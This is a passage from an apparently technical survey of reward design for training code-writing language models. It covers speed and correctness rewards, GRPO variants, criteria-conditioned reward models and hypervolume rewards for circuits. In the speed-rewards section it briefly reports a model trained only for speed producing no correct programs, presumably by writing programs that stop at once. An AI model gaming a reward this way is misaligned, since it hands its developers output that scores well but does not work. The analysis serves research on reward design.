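Abel and colleagues tested how often rewards fail in small artificial environments, most with four situations and three possible actions in each. For each setting, they drew 200 random tasks, each a set of acceptable behaviours, and checked whether a Markov reward could make exactly those behaviours the best. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no such reward, and the share that did fell as the acceptable behaviours became more different from one another. Random tasks may not resemble the ones people care about, so the exact shares mean little. The method for checking is more useful, because it either finds a working reward in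 a reasonable time or establishes that there is none. It applies only to finite environments and doesn't test whether a reward is easy to learn from.

Bowling, Martin, Abel and Dabney then worked out exactly when the reward hypothesis holds, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023). Their conditions are the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, plus one about how the value of later events relates to the value of earlier ones. The first axiom, completeness, requires a person to be able to compare any two options. The hypothesis is therefore true of people whose goals meet these conditions, but it can't be used to argue that a client must have a complete ranking of programs, because completeness is one of the conditions.

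Designers who begin with several goals often end up with a single reward. In *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, Yu, Wu and Ke trained simulated robots using tests instead of a hand-written reward. They compare this to driving, where people want to arrive within a certain time, safely and in reasonable comfort, rather than as fast as possible. Some tests are pass-or-fail and others measure performance on a scale. The robot's aim is to pass every pass-or-fail test, so any two attempts that do count as equally good.

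Learning from the tests still requires a number. Yu and colleagues compare pairs of attempts using a fixed order of priority, in which pass-or-fail results come before measurements and harder tests count for more. They then fit a function R so that the estimated probability of the first attempt being better is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

The target for each pair is 1 if the first attempt is better, 0 if the second is, and 0.5 if they are equally good. On a standard set of simulated control tasks, this method matched or outperformed hand-written rewards. The priority rule ranks every pair or marks it as a tie, so it never treats two attempts as incomparable.

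The problem would arise if people comparing programs marked 0.5 whenever they could not rank two of them. Suppose they mark 0.5 for A against B, 0.5 for A+ against B, and 1 for A+ against A. No function R can match all three, because the first two require A and A+ to have the same value and the third requires A+ to have a higher one. The best fit, counting each pair once, puts A+ about 0.76 above B and A about 0.76 below it. The formula then gives A+ a 68 per cent chance of being better than B, although the people could not rank the two. An agent trained to increase R would learn to write A+ instead of B.

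## Training code models on several qualities at once

Most rewards for training code models come from tests, but the maintainers in METR's study rejected many changes that had passed the tests. Some researchers therefore also reward speed and other qualities. The formula that combines the scores affects which of two qualities the model gives up when it can't improve both.

### How the training works

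A language model writes a program one token at a time, picking each token according to probabilities. Reinforcement learning adjusts those probabilities by repeating four steps.

1. The model writes several programs for one problem, often 8 or 16.
2. A computer runs each program on a set of tests.
3. A formula turns the results into a reward for each program.
4. The training software makes programs with above-average rewards more likely next time and programs with below-average rewards less likely.

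Suppose a model writes 16 programs for a problem, and each gets a reward of 1 if it passes every test and −1 if it fails any. If 4 pass, the average reward is −0.5, so the passing programs are 1.5 above average and the failing ones are 0.5 below. If all 16 pass, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the problem even if some of the programs are much faster or clearer than others.

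*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and sorts the ways of combining several scores into five groups.

| Method | What it does | Use in the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Adds the scores, with weights chosen in advance | Common |
| Normalised weights | Puts the scores on similar scales before adding them | Rarely reported |
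| Adaptive weights | Lets one score affect whether or how much another counts | A few early examples |
| Constraints | Uses one result as a filter for the others | Mostly implicit |
| Pareto-aware methods | Take account of which programs are undominated | None |

PPO-Coder, a system with fixed weights, adds a score for test results to scores for structural similarity to a reference solution. Masud and colleagues warn that similarity scores, which differ for nearly every program, can dominate the test score when almost every program fails. They advise researchers never to let a good score on another quality make up for failed tests, and to report how much their results change with the weights.

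### Six ways to reward speed

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of reward formulas. It uses problems from programming competitions so that a model's programs can be ranked by speed against the many solutions people have submitted.

The original tests ran for only 0.088 seconds on average, too short to separate fast programs from slow ones, so the researchers generated larger inputs. Timing was also unreliable on the machines that were training the model. When the same code was timed there repeatedly, its rank among the human solutions moved by 41 percentage points on average, so the researchers ran the programs on separate machines. They kept 1,302 problems with a wide enough range of running times and set aside 302 of them for testing.

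Each program gets two results. Let c be 1 if it passes the correctness tests and 0 otherwise, and let g be 1 if it is fast enough and 0 otherwise. In the runs compared below, "fast enough" meant ranking in the top 30 per cent of human solutions, averaged over the tests. In simplified form, the six rewards are:

- *correctness only*: 1 if c = 1, otherwise −1;
- *speed only*: 1 if g = 1, otherwise −1;
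- *collapsed*: 1 if c = 1 and g = 1, otherwise −1;
- *two-gate*: −1 if c = 0, a middle value m if c = 1 and g = 0, and 1 if both are 1;
- *blended*: w × (correctness-only reward) + (1 − w) × (speed-only reward), where w is a weight between 0 and 1;
- *multitask*: the correctness-only and speed-only rewards as two separate objectives in the same training run.

The next table shows what four kinds of program earn, with m set to 0 and w to 1/2.

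| Reward | Correct and fast | Correct but slow | Wrong but fast | Wrong and slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Speed only | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Collapsed | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Two-gate | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Blended | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Each formula sets a rate of exchange between correctness and speed. Suppose a model can attempt a problem with a simple, slow method that works 80 per cent of the time, or with a fast method that is harder to get right. If the fast method works with probability f, its average reward is f − (1 − f), or 2f − 1, under the correctness-only, two-gate and collapsed rewards. The slow method averages 0.8m − 0.2, where m is the reward for a correct but slow program. The fast method therefore earns more when

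f > 0.8 × (1 + m)/2.

The fast method has to work more than 80 per cent of the time with the correctness-only reward (m = 1), and more than 40 per cent of the time with a two-gate reward where m = 0. With the collapsed reward (m = −1), any chance of success is enough. The blended reward in the table favours the fast method even if it never works, because a fast program that fails earns 0, while the slow method averages −0.2.

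### What the rewards did to correctness and speed

Chambon and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen 2.5 7B, with each reward. The first two columns of results below give their figures for the test problems. The last column is the second divided by the first.

| Reward | Correct (%) | Correct and in the faster half of human solutions (%) | Share of correct programs in the faster half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
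| Correctness only | 46.9 | 20.6 | 44 |
| Speed only | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Collapsed | 46.2 | 31.3 | 68 |
| Two-gate | 47.6 | 29.8 | 63 |
| Blended | 35.8 | 25.4 | 71 |
| Multitask | 30.3 | 21.8 | 72 |

The speed-only model wrote no correct programs, presumably because a program that stops immediately is very fast. The blended reward cut the number of correct programs by about a quarter, and the multitask reward cut it by about a third. Most of their correct programs were fast, although these models may have been solving mainly the easier problems.

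The collapsed and two-gate rewards raised the share of programs that were both correct and fast by about half, with practically no loss of correctness. This is evidence against a strict conflict between the two qualities. With the same tests, rewarding correct programs in proportion to their average running time lowered correctness from 46.9 to 43.1 per cent and raised the share of correct and fast programs only from 20.6 to 21.7 per cent. The two-gate reward did better on both measures, so this result alone does not establish a trade-off. A Pareto front of training methods, like one of programs, depends on what people have tried.

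Some of the conflict remained. In one variant, a strict time limit on each test, taken from the best fifth of human solutions, reduced correctness to 39.2 per cent. The larger model, Qwen 2.5 32B, also showed a trade-off between rewards that had worked well on the small one. The correctness-only reward gave 60.0 per cent correct programs and 28.7 per cent correct and fast ones. A two-gate reward with several speed levels gave 59.6 and 36.3 per cent, and the collapsed reward gave 55.7 and 39.6 per cent. None of the three beats another on both measures. The two-gate reward looks better than correctness only, since it lowers correctness by less than half a point, but choosing between it and the collapsed reward depends on whether 3.3 more points of correct and fast programs matter more than 3.9 fewer points of correct ones.

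The small model's results don't settle that choice either. The two-gate reward produced slightly more correct programs and the collapsed reward slightly more fast ones, but a gap of 1.4 points on 302 problems could easily be due to chance. Under a different measure of speed, the collapsed reward produced more of both.

Rewarding speed in finer detail produced fewer programs that were both correct and fast. A two-gate reward can give each correct program a value of 1 − q, where q is its rank among human solutions as a fraction, with 0 for the fastest. With this reward, 24.3 per cent of programs were correct and in the faster half, compared with 29.8 per cent when the reward had a single speed threshold. Chambon and colleagues think that the threshold removes some of the noise in the timings. When they raised the lowest reward for a correct program from 0 to 0.5, the share of correct and fast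 programs fell to 21.4 per cent and correctness did not improve.

How well a reward trains a model is poor evidence that it ranks programs as people would. The collapsed reward gives a slow program that works the same −1 as a program that crashes. Few people who needed a working program would rate the two equally, but the model still learned to write correct code, because only correct programs could earn the higher reward.

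### How normalisation changes the weights

Many of these systems compare the programs for one problem with a method called *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. It turns each program's reward R_i into an *advantage*, which determines how strongly the model moves towards or away from that program:

A_i = (R_i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards are spread. With several qualities, the usual approach is to add the scores before applying the formula. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying the formula to each score separately, then adding the results. The order can change which program the model learns to prefer.

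Take three correct programs with speed scored out of 100 and clarity scored out of 10.

| Program | Speed | Clarity | Total | Advantage if scores are added first | Sum of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 2 | 62 | 0.79 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Y | 50 | 8 | 58 | 0.34 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Z | 40 | 5 | 45 | −1.13 | −1 + 0 = −1 |

Adding the speed and clarity scores before normalising moves the model most strongly towards X, whereas normalising each score first moves it towards Y and neither towards nor away from X. The standard deviation is 10 for speed and 3 for clarity, so dividing each score by its standard deviation makes one point of clarity count as much as 3.3 points of speed.

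Adding the scores first makes speed matter more simply because it was scored out of 100. But if the scores are normalised first, how much speed offsets a point of clarity depends on the spread of scores in each group, and nobody chose that ratio. Suppose the clarity scores had been 4.9, 5.1 and 5.0. Their standard deviation would be 0.1, and the separate advantages would be the same as before. Y would still come first, although it would be only 0.2 points clearer than X and still 10 points slower. The model would be learning from a difference in clarity that might be noise.

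Liu and colleagues address a different problem, which is that GRPO can give a program the same advantage whether it earns one reward or two. Suppose a group has two programs and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one program earns nothing and the other earns one reward, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second program earns both rewards, the advantages are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. Liu and colleagues instead normalise each reward separately, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case, so the model learns more from a program that earns both. A further step then rescales the advantages across all the problems in a batch. They report that this method outperformed GRPO on tool use, mathematical problems and writing code.

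They also found that when one goal is much easier than another, the model tends to pursue the easy one even if the designer gives the difficult one a larger weight. They therefore gave the easy reward only when the difficult one reached a threshold. Weights worked more predictably with this condition in place. The collapsed and two-gate rewards apply the same condition to speed and correctness.

A designer can also subtract the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Chambon and colleagues do this, partly because dividing could turn one chance fluctuation in timing into a large advantage when the group's rewards are nearly equal.

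### Correlations between rewards

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the designer's weights within each group and change only how much the group counts. They add the scores first and subtract the average, as GRPO does, but divide by a number that depends on the correlations between the scores:

A_i = (R_i − average reward) / √(sum of the correlations between all pairs of scores).

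The sum includes each score's correlation with itself, which is 1, and counts every other pair twice. For X, Y and Z, the correlation between speed and clarity is −0.5, so the sum is 1 + 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. The advantages are 7, 3 and −10. X still comes first, and the three advantages are in the same proportions as under GRPO. If the correlation were 0.5, the divisor would be √3, and the same differences in total reward would produce smaller advantages. The method therefore gives more weight to a group in which qualities conflict than to one in which they rise together, if the differences in total reward are the same.

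For their coding experiment, Hu and colleagues added seven rewards with fixed weights.

| What the program must do | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Follow the required format | 0.05 |
| Have valid syntax | 0.05 |
| Compile | 0.05 |
| Run without an error | 0.25 |
| Pass every test | 0.60 |
| Resemble the structure of a reference solution | 0.30 |
| Run faster than the reference solution, if it passes every test | 0.20 |

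A program that fails a test can earn at most 0.70, while one that passes them all earns at least 0.95, so under these weights similarity can't make up for an error. But among correct programs, the weights favour similarity over speed. The speed reward is 0.20 times the fraction of running time saved. A correct program with the reference's exact structure and speed earns 1.30, while one that takes half the time but is only half as similar in structure earns 1.25. A client who wanted a better algorithm would probably choose the second program, and CorrGRPO can't correct this because it doesn't change the weights.

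After training with CorrGRPO, the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 55 of 228 test problems, compared with 36 for GRPO and 37 for GDPO. Of the correct programs that the researchers could time, 51 per cent were faster than the reference solution, compared with 45 per cent for GRPO and 41 per cent for GDPO. Hu and colleagues also report that, across four model sizes, every undominated combination of correctness and speed came from CorrGRPO. One of these came from the smallest model, which had the highest share of fast programs, at 68 per cent, but solved only nine problems. With so few programs, that percentage is too uncertain to support a claim about the shape of the Pareto front.

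CorrGRPO no longer dominates GRPO if the share of programs that run without an error is also counted. For the 7-billion-parameter model, that share was 86 per cent with GRPO and 81 per cent with CorrGRPO. The extra measure is not very important, since most of the additional programs that ran still gave wrong answers. The experiment also gives only weak support for normalising each reward separately. GDPO's average result on four coding benchmarks was within 0.2 points of GRPO's at the three smaller model sizes and 1.6 points higher at the largest.

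### Giving the reward model the criteria

All of these formulas fix the importance of each quality before training, so the same reward applies to every client. A reward model could instead take the client's criteria c as an input along with the program p, and its score f(p, c) would then depend on context.

In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained reward models of this kind. A user chooses any combination of five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability and maintainability. The model then gives each program a single score. They trained the models on more than 350,000 pairs of programs in which one was better on a particular criterion. Many of the pairs came from changes that open-source projects had accepted, where the new version of a file was presumably better than the old one in the respect the change was meant to improve.

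They also built a test of about 8,900 pairs in eight programming languages. Existing reward models showed limited ability on it to judge anything except correctness. They report that stating the criteria in words let their own models learn several kinds of preference with little interference between them, and that judging other qualities did not necessarily make a model worse at judging correctness.

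This is encouraging, but accuracy on each criterion is only indirect evidence that rankings change when they should. If the faster program in every speed pair were also the clearer one, and the clearer program in every clarity pair were also the faster one, a model could do well on both sets by ignoring the stated criterion and rewarding general tidiness. A direct test would use pairs in which each program is better on a different criterion, such as Prechelt's C++ II and Python I. C++ II uses about a quarter of the memory, while Python I is much shorter and probably easier to read. The model should prefer C++ II when the criterion is memory use and Python I when it is readability. The share of such pairs for which the model reverses its ranking correctly would show how well it responds to context.

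*CriterAlign* (2026) instead has a language model write its own criteria for each task. The model is asked for 16 to 20 criteria likely to decide which of two solutions people will prefer overall, and at most two of them may merely check whether a solution is adequate. This may help when the task description implies what matters. But two clients who give the same description will get the same criteria, even if one cares about memory and the other about readability.

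Stating criteria also doesn't settle how to trade them off. If a client asks a Themis model to consider both speed and readability, the model still returns one number per program, and the training data rather than the client determines how the two are weighted.

### Rewarding a set of programs

A client who can't say how much of one quality to trade for another might prefer to choose from several good programs. In *The GISMOE challenge*, Harman, Langdon and colleagues (2012) proposed a programming environment that would offer this choice. A designer would supply a program that met the functional requirements, and the environment would generate versions with the same function but different trade-offs between qualities such as speed, size and power consumption. It would use *genetic programming*, which repeatedly alters programs and keeps promising variants. The designer would then explore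 the Pareto front and pick versions for different machines. This position paper for a conference keynote set out a research programme.

To train a model for this purpose, somebody has to score a whole set of programs. One common measure is *hypervolume*, the size of the region of scores that the set dominates, starting from a chosen reference point. With speed and clarity as the two axes and (0, 0) as the reference point, A (9, 1) covers a rectangle with an area of 9, B (1, 9) covers another with an area of 9, and C (4, 4) covers 16. The rectangles overlap, so the combined area is less than their total. It can be added up in strips:

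- speed from 0 to 1, where B reaches a clarity of 9: 1 × 9 = 9;
- speed from 1 to 4, where C reaches a clarity of 4: 3 × 4 = 12;
- speed from 4 to 9, where A reaches a clarity of 1: 5 × 1 = 5.

The hypervolume is 26. Without C, it would be 17, so C contributes 9. Removing either A or B alone would leave 21, so each contributes 5. D (3, 3) contributes nothing because C covers its whole rectangle. A reward based on these contributions would encourage a model to write C, which no weighted sum would rank above both A and B.

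The contributions depend on the reference point and on the scales.

| How the scores are measured | A's contribution | B's contribution | C's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| From (0, 0) | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| From (−1, −1) | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| From (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| From (0, 0), using square roots of the scores | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Moving the reference point down by one makes A and B more valuable than C, and moving it up by one makes them worthless. Multiplying all the speed scores by a constant changes every contribution in the same proportion, but taking their square roots makes the three programs equally valuable. A designer who uses hypervolume avoids choosing weights for the qualities but still has to choose a reference point and decide whether to transform the scores.

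Hypervolume also gives each set a single number, so it can't represent every comparison between sets. A and B together have a hypervolume of 17 and C alone has 16, but a client who wants one program with no serious weakness would prefer the set with only C.

### A test on circuit designs

*Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Takeshita, Uebayashi and colleagues, 2026) uses hypervolume to train models that write Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. The qualities are power consumption, delay and area, which software can estimate from the code. Each score is the reference circuit's value divided by the new circuit's value, so a circuit that uses half as much power as the reference scores 2 for power.

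The model writes one circuit at a time and sees its earlier circuits with their measurements. A circuit that fails its tests earns 0. One that passes earns

1 + the amount by which it increases the set's hypervolume, measured from (0, 0, 0) and limited to 3.

Suppose the first circuit matches the reference, with scores of (1, 1, 1). It adds a volume of 1 and receives a reward of 2. A copy of it adds no volume and receives 1. A circuit that uses half the power but twice the area, with scores of (2, 1, 0.5), adds 0.5 and receives 1.5. The model is therefore rewarded for finding a new trade-off as well as for improving a circuit on every score.

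The researchers compared this reward with the product of the three scores, which is the volume a circuit would cover alone. Apart from the limit, the two rewards differ only once the set contains a circuit. The table shows how much of the best known circuits' hypervolume each method covered after ten attempts, as a percentage averaged over 45 problems with 30 runs each.

| Training | Smaller model (%) | Larger model (%) |
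|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 19.1 | 38.4 |
| Product reward, one circuit at a time | 18.0 | 37.8 |
| Product reward, with earlier circuits shown | 21.6 | 32.0 |
| Hypervolume reward, with earlier circuits shown | 32.4 | 43.2 |

With the product reward, a model that was shown its earlier circuits often repeated one, since a copy received the same reward as the original. Penalizing repetition made the circuits more varied but did not match the hypervolume reward. The improvement over the original models was 13.3 points for the smaller model (95 per cent confidence interval 2.1 to 24.8) and 4.8 points for the larger one (0.6 to 9.0). The method probably helps, but how much is uncertain.

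The evaluation used a different reference point from the training. Takeshita and colleagues rescaled each quality so that the worst value in any method's circuits became 0, and measured hypervolume from a point very close to that. As in the third row of the table for A, B and C, a circuit with the worst area then adds almost nothing to the hypervolume, even if it uses the least power. The evaluation therefore understates the value of that circuit to a designer who needs it.

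The choice of training problems also gives some evidence of how often qualities conflict. The researchers started with 889 usable problems, had a model write several circuits for each, and looked for problems where smaller circuits tended to be slower. They found only 78, or 9 per cent. In the rest, area and delay showed no such conflict, at least among the circuits this model wrote. For those problems, a single reward might work nearly as well.

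Researchers have tested the method on only this one benchmark, with three qualities that software can measure. The model's input must also hold earlier circuits, which limits how large a front the model can consider. The advantage of training shrinks with more attempts. When the researchers pooled the circuits from 30 separate runs, the original version of the larger model covered about as much of the front as the trained one, so a team that could run hundreds of attempts for each design would gain little from the training.
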